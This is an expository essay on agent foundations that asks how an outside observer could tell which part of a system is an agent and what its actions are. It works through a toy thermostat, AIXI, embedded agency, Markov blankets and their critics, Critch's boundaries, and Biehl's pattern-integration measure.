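# How an outside observer could identify an agent and its actions

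## What formal models of agents take as given

In the usual working definition, an agent is something that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists all build formal models of agents. Nearly all of these models start with the world already divided into the agent and its environment, and with the variables through which the two affect each other already named. Agent foundations, the branch of theory concerned with what agents are, partly examines this starting point. One approach is to imagine an outside observer who sees a system's states change but has no labels to go by. The observer has to work out which part of the system, if any, is an agent, and which events are that agent's actions.

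### A thermostat without labels

A thermostat is a convenient test case because it is familiar and people disagree about whether it counts as an agent. In a very crude version, at each time step the air in a room is cold or warm, a metal strip is straight or bent, and a boiler is off or on. The strip is straight if the air was cold one step earlier, and bent if it was warm. The boiler is on if the strip was straight one step earlier, and off if it was bent. The air is warm if the boiler was on one step earlier, and cold if it was off. Each of these rules fails at random one time in ten, because contacts stick and people open windows.

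Anyone who has installed a thermostat will say that the strip senses the air and that switching the boiler is its action. Suppose an observer has only a record in which the three variables are called X, Y and Z and every state is 0 or 1. The record shows a ring in which X influences Y, Y influences Z, and Z influences X, with equal noise in all three links. The location of a reversal in this ring depends on the labels. At first the boiler does the opposite of what the strip does, while the other two links copy, but if the observer swaps 0 and 1 for the strip, the reversal moves to the link between air and strip. The number of reversals stays odd under every relabelling (engineers call this negative feedback), but that is a property of the whole ring, so it doesn't identify the agent. Forcing one of the variables doesn't help either, because whichever one the observer forces, the next one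 responds nine times in ten. The observer could equally call the air the agent and say that it observes the boiler and acts on the strip.

A real room offers more clues than this toy example, but a more detailed description does not obviously supply the missing labels. In the lecture *Defining agency*, Baltieri (2023) shows the equations of the Standard Model of particle physics and asks, "Where are these actions?" The equations have terms for forces and particles but none for actions. Baltieri distinguishes happenings, which result from purely mechanical causes, from actions, which an agent does, and physics seems to provide only happenings. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) find the same difficulty in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. The best known is Conway's Game of Life. Apart from chance, the rule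 already determines what happens in every cell, so no pattern in the grid can make anything else happen.

### The usual models and their labels

In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, an agent receives an observation and a numerical reward at each step and responds with an action. The environment then produces the next observation and reward. The most common version, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward rule. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's next action based on what it has observed and done. The value of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes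 that the agent and environment are cleanly separated, with well-defined channels between them.

AIXI separates agent from environment more starkly. It is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes agent and environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. In cycle k, the agent machine p writes an action yₖ on one shared tape. The environment machine q reads it and writes a percept xₖ, made up of an observation and a reward rₖ, on a second shared tape, which p reads before the next cycle. Each machine also has a private work tape. If q is known and the agent runs for m cycles, the best agent is the p that maximises r₁ + … + rₘ. If q is unknown, AIXI weights every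 environment program that fits the history so far by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, then picks the action with the highest weighted reward, assuming it will continue to choose well. No computer can do this calculation exactly.

Hutter notes that the definitions of p and q are symmetrical until rewards are introduced, since each machine reads one tape and writes the other. He breaks the symmetry by declaring part of one machine's input to be reward, because humans will eventually be the environment and want to decide what is good. He adds that the environment could also interpret the agent's outputs as containing a reward. An outside observer who saw both tapes without labels therefore could not tell from the structure alone which machine was the agent.

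Game theory starts with a list of players, a list of moves for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can each wait or go, and the theorist works out what each will do given what the other might do. If the theorist wants the drivers to communicate, he or she adds a list of messages to the model. The theorist simply stipulates which actions count as messages, such as a flash of the headlights but not a sweep of the wipers.

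| Settled in advance | Reinforcement learning | AIXI | A game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Whatever holds the policy | Machine p | Each listed player |
| Inputs and outputs | Observations and rewards in, actions out | Two shared tapes | What a player knows when moving, and the move |
| Possible actions | A fixed set, sometimes one per state | The symbols p may write | A list for each player |
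| Time | Numbered steps | Numbered cycles, agent first | An order of moves, or simultaneous moves |
| Messages | No separate category | No separate category | A listed set, where the game allows talk |

The perception-action loop needs neither a reward nor a prior list of actions. It consists of two random processes, one for the agent's memory and one for the environment, and the next state of each depends on the present states of both. Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), traces the idea back at least to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in 1920 and credits Beer with a dynamical-systems version in 1995. Whatever in the environment affects the next memory state is a perception, and whatever in the memory affects the next environment state is an action. However, somebody must first have divided the world into the two processes. With the thermostat, the loop yields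 actions if one puts the strip in the first process and the air and boiler in the second, but it yields them just as readily if one puts the air in the first. Biehl and Polani call the assumption of two processes convenient and say that nobody has formally established whether it is justified.

### Why theorists assume the labels

Formal models of agents mostly take an agent's inputs and outputs as given because the modeler already knows them. The engineer of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, chose its bump sensor and motors. Even so, where to draw the boundary between agent and environment is a choice. Sutton and Barto's rule, repeated in the notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to its environment, and so do a person's muscles and skeleton. The rule is sensible for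 someone building a learning system, but an observer can't use it to find an agent, because applying it requires already knowing what the agent is and what it can change.

The mathematics is also hard to do without these labels. A policy is a function from histories to actions, so it can't be defined until there is a set of actions and a record of observations. Value is a sum over the rewards received through the interface, and the optimal policy is the best one the interface permits. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an agent's optimal policy can change with the boundary. The achievable value can change too, as the toy room shows. Suppose the goal is warm air. If the agent is the strip and boiler together, and its action is the boiler's state, it can achieve warm air in at most 90% of steps. If the agent is the strip alone, the unreliable contact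 belongs to the environment and the maximum is 82% (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the cases where two failures cancel).

How much to include in the interface is partly a matter of taste. Hutter observes that input and output spaces can in principle be made arbitrarily large without loss, but that an agent learning tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor must also learn to see and draw.

Researchers who do ask whether something is an agent still tend to assume that the system has already been identified. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a system's behaviour to compute the probability that it is an agent. To simplify matters, they "assume a clearly identified system" with a sequence of inputs and a sequence of outputs. Their method needs this assumption because it compares explanations of the outputs given the inputs. Baltieri criticises reinforcement learning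 for explaining agency by leaving other concepts undefined.

### The Cartesian boundary

Writers on AI alignment call the assumed line between agent and environment the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, defines it as a boundary that only sensory information can cross going in and only motor outputs can cross going out. His two examples of violations are a person eating a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how they think as well as what they see, and an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. Neither is possible in a Cartesian universe, because the environment can only send an agent more data. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, contrasts this with a "naturalistic agent" such as a human being, who is made of the same kind of atoms as their surroundings.

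Hutter notes in his own paper that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, before it has had time to learn about batteries. The formalism can represent death only as a run of zero rewards.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head without having to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Her lack of well-defined channels matters most here. If the world contains a second robot with the same program and the same history as Emmy, then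 whatever she decides, the other decides too. Demski and Garrabrant say that whether the other robot's movement is part of her output depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

Emmy also lacks a list of possible actions. Alexei can treat the game as a function, try out inputs in his head, and choose the best. Emmy will do one thing, and her doing it is a fact about the world she is in. This causes a problem when she calculates expected payoffs. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take the ten-dollar bill, the probability of taking it is zero, so the expected payoff of taking it is 0/0, which is undefined. An outside observer is in a similar position, because a record of a system's behaviour doesn't include the other actions it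 could have taken.

Theorists have tried to put AIXI inside its world, with mixed results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why the original AIXI cannot be there. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments below a certain level of computational difficulty, and AIXI itself is above that level, so its hypotheses never include an environment that contains another AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct repair, an agent that predicts its own actions and its percepts as a single sequence generated by the same laws. They test it in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action before it. Ordinary AIXI always gives the correct percepts at least some fixed positive probability, but for the repaired agent that probability shrinks to zero on some action sequences. I don't think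 this failure is fatal, because an adversary has to choose those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one itself. They also prove that the agent learns every deterministic environment if its predictions are rescaled to sum to one.

Even here, every odd entry in the sequence is labelled "action" and every even one "percept". Orseau and Ring went further and made the agent only a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape, which is close to what an observer without labels sees. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

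### A policy that never changes

The Cartesian picture also assumes that the policy, the rule that turns histories into actions, stays the same while the environment changes from one step to the next. This assumption is often harmless. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner runs the same program every time someone switches it on, so a fixed rule that maps bumps to wheel speeds describes it well enough.

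Much of the theory of agents assumes that an agent's policy or reward function stays fixed over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which reconstructs a reward function from a record of behaviour, assumes that a single function explains the whole record. If the function could change arbitrarily at each step, any behaviour would fit and there would be nothing to reconstruct. But people change. An observer who uses a single policy to model a child at four and at fourteen has to attribute the difference in behaviour to the environment, because no other part of the model can vary. Hardware raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Sensors drift, motors slip and computation takes time, so no physical controller is exactly a function from inputs to outputs.

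One can modify the model to let some actions rewrite part of the policy. But if actions can rewrite every part of it, the standard results on learning and planning no longer apply. Before looking for a policy, the observer then also has to establish that there was a single policy.

### Some tools

Most of the proposed methods for finding agents use a few ideas from probability, and the toy room can illustrate all of them.

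A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. Over a long run, the boiler is on in half of all steps, so its state is a random variable that equals "on" with probability 1/2.

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from air to strip, from strip to boiler, and from boiler to the air of the following step. Each arrow represents what would happen to the effect if someone intervened to change the cause. If someone holds the strip straight by hand, the boiler comes on nine times in ten at the next step. Switching the boiler by hand affects the strip only after it has affected the air.

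Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning either of the two does not help predict the other. For example, if the air is cold now, the boiler has an 82% chance of being on two steps later. If the observer also knows that the strip was straight at the step in between, the chance is 90%, whether the air was cold or warm.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. The boiler's state has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the strip's state one step earlier leaves 0.47 bits (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1), and knowing only the air's state two steps earlier leaves 0.68 bits. If the contact never failed, knowing the strip's state would leave no uncertainty about the boiler's.

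A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, not on earlier ones. The air, strip and boiler together form a Markov chain, but the air alone does not. In the long run, the air's present temperature doesn't help predict its next one, but its temperature two steps ago does, because the next reading will be the opposite of that one about 76% of the time. If an observer records only part of a system, that part can therefore appear to have a memory that is actually stored in the parts left out.

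### What the observer has to find out

Without the labels, the observer faces a series of questions, each of which leans on the answers to those before it:

1. Which part of the world is the agent, if any part is? In the toy room it might be the strip, the strip and boiler together, or nothing.
2. What passes between that part and the rest, and through which variables?
3. Which of the changes that come out of it are actions, and which merely happen? A contact that closes because the air is cold and a contact that closes because it is stuck look the same from the boiler's side.
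4. Would the candidate have behaved differently if its behaviour had had different consequences? Watching may not settle this, and the observer may have to intervene.
5. Which of its actions, if any, are communications to another agent?
6. Does the behaviour serve a goal, or does a plain mechanical rule describe it just as well?
7. How many of these answers would change if the observer had described the same world with different variables?

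## Deciding which part of the world is the agent

A natural way to look for an agent without labels is to look for a boundary. A cell has a membrane and a person has skin, and what happens inside mostly affects the rest of the world through that surface. An observer who has only a table of probabilities can't see a membrane, but a barrier between two parts of a system leaves a statistical trace called a Markov blanket.

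### Markov blankets

Let I, B and O be three sets of variables, for "inside", "blanket" and "outside". B is a Markov blanket between I and O if, for every value of B that can occur,

p(I, O | B) = p(I | B) × p(O | B).

In other words, the inside and the outside are conditionally independent given the blanket.

Judea Pearl introduced the term in his work on causal graphs. In a graph without loops, the smallest blanket around a single variable consists of its direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children) and the other direct causes of those effects (its co-parents). The co-parents are included because two independent causes become informative about each other once we know their common effect. For example, if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

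Suppose there are five variables in a row, X₁ to X₅, where X₁ is a fair coin toss and each later variable matches the one before it with a probability of 90%. If X₁ is 1, then X₅ is 1 with a probability of 70%. If the observer also knows that X₃ is 1, the probability is 82%, whether X₁ is 1 or 0. So X₃ is a blanket between the two variables on its left and the two on its right. Similarly, X₂ is a blanket between X₁ and the three variables to the right of X₂, X₄ is a blanket between X₅ and the three variables to the left of X₄, and X₂ and X₄ together form a blanket around X₃. There are 36 ways to label the five variables "inside", "blanket" or "outside" so that at least one is inside, at least one is outside, and no inside variable is next to an outside one, and all of them satisfy the definition.

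The five variables could represent five dominoes, or five people passing on a rumour. In the toy room, the strip is a blanket between the air one step earlier and the boiler one step later. Blankets are so common that finding one is very weak evidence of an agent, and anyone who wants to use them to identify agents has to add another condition.

### Friston's blankets and their critics

The best-known attempt is part of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists in a steady state behind a blanket can be described as making inferences about what lies outside. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) defines a thing "stipulatively" by its blanket. It divides the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states do not influence, and active states, which the external states do not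 influence. In a bacillus, for example, the internal states are those within the cell, the sensory states are those of its surface, and the active states include the protein filaments just beneath the surface. If this works, it gives the observer both a boundary and an interface, and Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) count it among the most encompassing accounts of the perception-action loop.

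Friston demonstrated the idea in 2013 with a simulated "primordial soup". Particles move through a viscous fluid and affect each other at short range through Newtonian and electrochemical forces. When the soup seems to have settled, Friston records which particles affect which others electrochemically. He then uses a standard method for finding clusters in graphs to pick the eight most densely coupled particles. He calls these eight internal, and he calls their parents, children and co-parents the blanket. In the simulated fluid, the blanket surrounds the internal particles much as a membrane would.

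*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) argues that this procedure does not discover a boundary. The membrane is unsurprising, because when forces work only at short range, the particles that affect a cluster must be the ones around it. Friston also gives no reason for building the graph from the electrochemical forces alone. Most importantly, he had to choose the internal particles before he could trace their blanket. The paper uses a small graph to show that choosing a different internal variable produces a different blanket, so the blanket can't determine which variables are internal.

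They also find a problem with co-parents, which they illustrate with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make certain spinal neurons fire, and the neurons make the leg kick. Suppose the observer treats the brain's command as internal. The firing is an effect of the command, so it belongs to the blanket as an active state. But the hammer can also cause the firing, which makes it a co-parent, so the patient's boundary now includes the doctor's hammer. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because a bystander could also move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then join the blanket.

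This graph leaves out several steps, since the hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Adding these steps moves the blanket, and there is always a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish two concepts that they think the literature confuses. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model, and its location depends partly on which variables the modeller included. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, and arguing for one requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

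The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the boundary the Markov property picks out in a living agent is neither unique nor fixed. He welcomes this because it suits his view that minds can extend beyond the skull. He may well be right about minds, but this leaves the observer with many candidate boundaries.

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) finds two definitions of the blanket in Friston's work and proves by counterexample that neither implies the other. Under the first, which concerns influence, the rates of change of the internal and active states do not depend on the external states, and the rates of change of the external and sensory states do not depend on the internal states. Under the second, which concerns correlation, the internal and external states are independent, given the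 blanket, in the long-run distribution of the system's states at a single moment.

Their counterexamples are systems of continuous equations, but coin tosses are enough to show that a system can have one kind of blanket without the other. Suppose the boundary is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the inside and outside each copy the boundary's previous toss. Neither the inside nor the outside influences the other, so there is a blanket in the sense of influence. But the two always match, and the boundary's present toss doesn't explain the match, so there is no blanket in the sense of correlation. Now suppose the outside is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the inside copies the outside's previous toss. The inside and outside are independent at any one moment, although the outside completely controls the inside, so there is a blanket in the sense of correlation but not in the sense of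 influence.

Friston and colleagues concede the point about the definitions. They reply that the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and that much of the criticism is understandable because early formulations did not make this explicit. This restriction makes the theory more consistent, but the theory then covers fewer systems.

Researchers also disagree about the related question of whether "sensory" and "active" are accurate names. Some of Friston's papers add an assumption that rules out certain circular flows between the sets of states. Biehl and colleagues show that this assumption, combined with the condition on influence, makes the four sets form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states then no longer affect internal states directly, and active states no longer affect external states directly, so it is doubtful that the names mean what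 they seem to. Friston and colleagues answer that the chain is a special case, perhaps a common one where forces are short-range, and that their general version allows the direct influences.

Researchers still dispute how many systems meet the conditions. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examine when the conditions hold in linear random systems with weak coupling, and they argue that the principle as usually written is uninformative about many physical systems. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, defends the principle but accepts that their derivations are largely correct and that the usual version does not suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version about whole paths through time, instead of momentary states, would do better. The first coin example gives this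 some support, because once an observer knows the boundary's earlier toss, the inside and outside provide no further information about each other.

In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) trace the intuition behind Markov blankets to networks without loops or time. An agent that acts on its surroundings and then perceives the result is part of a loop that runs through time, so the intuition may not apply to it.

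### Critch's directed blankets

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposes a definition of a living system's boundary that is meant to apply to cells, people and nations. He divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts. The viscera Vₜ are the inside, the environment Eₜ is the outside, and the active boundary Aₜ and passive boundary Pₜ lie between them. The viscera mainly control the active boundary, which one can read as the system's actions. The environment mainly controls the passive boundary, which one can read as the system's perceptions. Everything in the world must belong to exactly one of the four parts.

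No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how much it leaks. His measure is conditional mutual information, Mut(X; Y | Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y, Z), which is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. At each step there are two leaks to measure:

- Infiltration: Mut(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)
- Exfiltration: Mut(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

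Infiltration is influence that reaches the viscera or the actions without passing through perception. Exfiltration is influence that leaves the viscera without passing through action. Critch combines the values for all steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. The boundary is perfect if infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

Suppose, for example, that a thermostat's switch copies its sensor's last reading nine times in ten, and that the rest of the time somebody in the room sets the switch by hand to the position they prefer. The reading and the preference are independent, and each is equally likely to be "on" or "off". Knowing the reading leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the switch. Knowing the preference as well leaves 0.234 bits, so the infiltration is about 0.05 bits per step. If the person always set the switch by hand, the infiltration would be one bit per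 step and the sensor would have no effect.

Critch also requires that the system follow a decision rule, at least approximately, and that its decisions maintain both the boundary and the rule itself. The rule takes the state of the viscera and both parts of the boundary at one step and gives probabilities for the state of the viscera and the active boundary at the next. Because the environment is not an input, the rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Unlike Friston, Critch thinks that many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything, and that they persist because they keep functioning as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise.

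Critch also uses the condition to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia open up to each other and exchange DNA, for example, a great deal leaks through both boundaries. But neither has violated the other's boundary if each opened up according to its own decision rule.

This is more specific than an ordinary blanket, but it probably still includes too many things. The essay *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* notes that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries, which usually last much longer than those of a living thing. A rock also seems to meet Critch's condition about decisions, because the rule "stay as you are" describes it very well and staying as it is preserves its boundary. Critch avoids the word "agent" because he thinks living systems are often not very agentic.

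The observer also needs a candidate to test, because Critch's formulas score a given division of the world into four parts but do not produce one. With only ten variables, each assigned entirely to one part, there are 1,048,576 divisions to score. The scores also depend on a probability distribution over possible histories. For example, a soap film's boundary scores well in a world where nothing ever touches the film, and much worse in one where things do.

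### Agents that move

A membrane also does not stay the same for long. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that living systems differ from machines because they continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries and other components. She therefore concludes that organisms do not have stable Markov blankets.

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher in agent foundations, found a related argument that does not depend on biology, which Demski (2023) published in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, but an agent can go to different places depending on what it perceives. For example, a beetle might be on a row of cells, where each variable is the state of one cell at one time. At the first step the beetle is in cell 3. At the second it is in cell 2 if there was light on the right, and in cell 4 if there was light on the left.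 No fixed set of cells at the second step contains only the beetle in both cases, because a set with just one of these cells sometimes misses the beetle, and a set with both always includes a cell without it. Using atoms as variables instead of cells doesn't avoid the problem, since the beetle eats and breathes, and which atoms it takes in depends on where it went.

As Demski points out, blankets are facts about probabilities before anyone has looked at the values, so the observer can't solve the problem by waiting to see which way the beetle goes. Once the observer knows every value, learning one variable gives no further information about any other, and every set of variables is trivially a blanket.

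Demski first marked the post as no longer endorsed, then later added a note that its argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets have to relate nicely to a causal model. A comment from John Wentworth, another writer on agent foundations, changed his mind. Wentworth pointed out that the definition requires only conditional independence, so the variables can be any quantities calculated from the state of the world, not just nodes of the original graph. The temperature of the beetle's shell is one such quantity. Its value comes from cell 2 in some histories and from cell 4 in others, but it is the same variable in all of them, and variables like it could form a blanket that travels with the beetle.

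Wentworth then objected to his own reply, saying that an observer who knew which functions of the world's state made up the blanket would presumably already know where the agent was. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature and the light falling on the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Both have a point. The observer need not know in advance where the beetle will be, but does need a rule that finds its shell in every possible history, and anyone with such a rule already knows how to recognise a beetle. The observer can use the blanket test to check the rule but not to find it. Wentworth still thinks that agent boundaries are basically Markov boundaries, and that the simplest version of the idea lacks a way to handle where the agent is.

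Allowing such variables also makes inputs and outputs harder to define. In a causal graph, the arrows into and out of a blanket provide at least a starting point, but a quantity calculated from the whole state of the world has no arrows of its own. One commenter on the post suggested building a second, higher-level causal graph whose interventions match interventions on the first. Another proposed that moving blankets are unproblematic because the intersection of several variables' blankets is itself a blanket, but that is false in general. In a three-by-three grid with arrows running right and down, the blankets of the top-left and top-right corners share only the variable between them, and knowing that variable does not split the remaining eight into two independent groups.

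Critch's definition may survive Eisenstat's argument, since Critch says that its four parts need not correspond to distinct regions of space. Before he changed his mind, Demski said in a conversation reported in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* that he knew of no framework that would work, though he saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist. According to the same post, three other alignment researchers disagreed with the criticism.

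### Patterns instead of variables

Biehl had proposed a different solution in the 2017 thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, which argues that a set of variables is the wrong kind of object to be an agent because it fails to meet three requirements: a thing can consist of several parts, it can occupy different variables at different times, and it can occupy different variables in different possible histories. The third is the difficulty with the beetle.

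Biehl and Polani therefore begin with values. They index each variable by a place and a time, so in the Game of Life a variable is the state of one cell at one step. A spatiotemporal pattern assigns values to any selection of these variables. For example, "cell 4 is live at step 2" is a pattern that gives a value to just one variable. A pattern that gives a value to every variable is a trajectory, which is a complete history of the world. An entity-set is whichever set of patterns the observer counts as things. The beetle going left and the beetle going right are two different patterns, and both can belong to the entity-set even though they occupy different cells. Biehl and Polani later use such pairs to define an entity's actions.

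The glider is a standard example of a moving thing in the Game of Life. In this game, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider has five live cells. At each step two of them die and two new ones appear, and after four steps the original shape is back, one cell further along the diagonal. After eight steps, the glider contains none of the cells it started with. Only the cells' states change, not their positions. The glider moves out of a blanket made of fixed cells almost immediately, but it can be described as a spatiotemporal pattern by listing which five cells are live at each step.

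An observer still has to decide which patterns count as things. In two papers from 2014, Randall Beer studied this question for the glider, the block (a two-by-two square that never changes) and the blinker (a row of three that rotates 90 degrees at every step). He drew on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea that a living thing is a network of processes that keep producing one another. He looked for this kind of closure in the glider and used it to derive the glider's boundary. The boundary has to include dead cells around the five live ones, because an extra live cell right next to a glider can disrupt it. Beer then worked out what he called the glider's cognitive domain, which includes a notion of what the glider can perceive. Biehl regards this work as a significant step towards a formal definition of agents but notes that the criteria for closure are informal.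 Beer says that a full formalisation would require further decisions about edge cases, such as a structure that briefly loses its closure or changes into another kind of structure.

Several methods can highlight gliders in a grid, but only one time step at a time, so the observer has to match the structures at one step with those at the next. This is easy while a glider travels alone, but collisions are especially awkward. If two gliders collide and one comes out, the methods can't determine which of the two it is, or whether it is new. Biehl says that Friston's blankets, at least as formulated in 2013, have the same problem. A criterion that applies to whole spatiotemporal patterns avoids the matching, because each candidate already includes its past and future.

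### Measuring whether a pattern holds together

Biehl's criterion is that every part of a thing should make every other part more probable. His reason is that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. If an observer sees the front half of a cat, the back half is very likely to be there too.

To turn this into a number, split the pattern into parts and compare the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

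log₂ [ p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ].

Biehl calculates this for every way of splitting the pattern into two or more parts and calls the minimum the pattern's complete local integration. If it is above zero, the pattern counts as an entity.

The simplest case is two fair bits that always agree. The pattern "both are 1" has probability 1/2. It can be split only one way, into two single bits that each have probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4. The ratio of the pattern's probability to this product is 2, so the integration is 1 bit. If the two bits are independent, the pattern has probability 1/4, so the ratio is 1 and the integration is 0.

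Integration is a property of a particular pattern of values, not of the variables themselves. Suppose the two bits agree only nine times in ten. The pattern "both are 1" then has a probability of 0.45 and an integration of 0.85 bits. The pattern "the first is 1 and the second is 0" has a probability of 0.05 and an integration of −2.3 bits, because each part makes the other less likely. The same two variables therefore form an entity in some histories and not in others.

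Taking the minimum prevents unrelated things from counting as one entity. Suppose two fair bits always agree and a third is independent of them. For the pattern "all three are 1", splitting it into three single bits gives a value of 1 bit, but separating only the third bit from the other two gives 0. The minimum is therefore 0, and the pattern is not integrated. For the same reason, a glider and an unrelated block on the far side of the grid do not make one entity.

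The method takes a lot of computation. There is one way to split two variables, but ten variables have 115,975 partitions (counting the one that leaves them whole), and the observer has to try almost all of them. Checking only two-part splits is not enough, because a pattern can score lower when cut into three. A glider's live cells over four steps already make twenty variables, which have about 52 trillion partitions. The observer has to repeat the search for each candidate pattern, and ten variables with two values each allow 59,048 patterns. Biehl accepts that the calculation is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

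The observer also has to supply the probabilities. The Game of Life's rule is deterministic, so they must come from a distribution over starting grids. If the observer fixes the starting grid exactly, every pattern that occurs has a probability of 1, as do all its parts, so its integration is log₂ 1 = 0. The glider then scores no higher than any arbitrary collection of cells. Integration depends on what else could have happened, which a single recording doesn't show.

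Even with the right probabilities, the criterion selects more than agents. Biehl notes that soap bubbles satisfy it. His thesis includes a simpler example, a system of two independent bits that never change. The pattern in which one bit is 1 for three steps in a row has a probability of 1/2. Splitting it into two parts gives a product of 1/4, and splitting it into three gives 1/8, so its integration is 1 bit. The first two steps on their own also score 1 bit, so the observer gets nested candidates. A crystal is similar on a larger scale, because the positions of a few atoms make the positions of the rest far more probable, though the crystal may stay unchanged for a century. To tell it from a beetle, the observer has to look at what passes between each of them and its surroundings.

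## Working out what passes between agent and environment

An observer who has drawn a boundary around a beetle can list the possible states of the beetle and its surroundings, but still has to work out which of them are actions or observations. Many differences inside the beetle don't affect the leaf under its feet, and the beetle responds to only a few of the differences outside it. If the boundary is right, the observer can try to derive the interface from which differences on each side affect the other.

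### Grouping states by their effects

Biehl and Polani show how to do this in a perception-action loop. Let m stand for a state of the agent's memory, e for a state of the environment, and e′ for the environment's next state. Two agent states m₁ and m₂ belong to the same group if

p(e′ | e, m₁) = p(e′ | e, m₂) for every e and every e′.

To get the actions, the observer groups together all agent states that have the same effect on the environment's next state, whatever state the environment is in now. Each group is an action. To get the observations, the observer swaps the roles and groups environment states in the same way, by their effect on the agent's next state.

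Suppose the agent has four states, a, b, c and d, and the environment is a single bit. Whatever the bit is now, its next value is 1 with probability 0.9 if the agent is in state a or b, and with probability 0.2 if the agent is in state c or d. The agent then has two actions, {a, b} and {c, d}. States a and b may still lead to different behaviour later, but the difference between them doesn't affect the bit's next value.

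Two behaviours count as the same action only if they have the same effect for every e. Pushing a door and standing beside it have the same effect when the door is locked but different effects when it isn't, so they are different actions even while the door is locked. They would be the same action if the observer's model of the world contained only locked doors.

The rule gives sensible answers in the toy room. If the strip is the agent, its environment has four states, because the air and the boiler each have two. The strip responds only to the air, so its observations are "cold" and "warm". Its actions are "straight" and "bent". If the agent is the strip and boiler together, it has four states, but the air responds only to the boiler, so those states form two actions, "on" and "off". The strip's position is then part of the agent's memory instead of an action.

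Biehl and Polani also state a theorem about this construction. Suppose the observer adds the new variables to the model, so that the agent affects the environment only through its actions and the environment affects the agent only through the observations. Every joint history then has exactly the same probability as before, so the new variables capture all the influence between agent and environment and add none. This holds because all the states in a group give the same probabilities for what happens next, so the group can stand in for the state. In the example, the environment's next bit depends only on whether the agent is in {a, b} or {c, d}.

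### An interface for every boundary

This rule assumes that the next step depends only on the present states, which is often false when the observer records only part of a system. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) removes the assumption by grouping whole histories. Two histories of the agent count as the same action if, whatever the environment's history, they give the same probabilities for the environment's next state.

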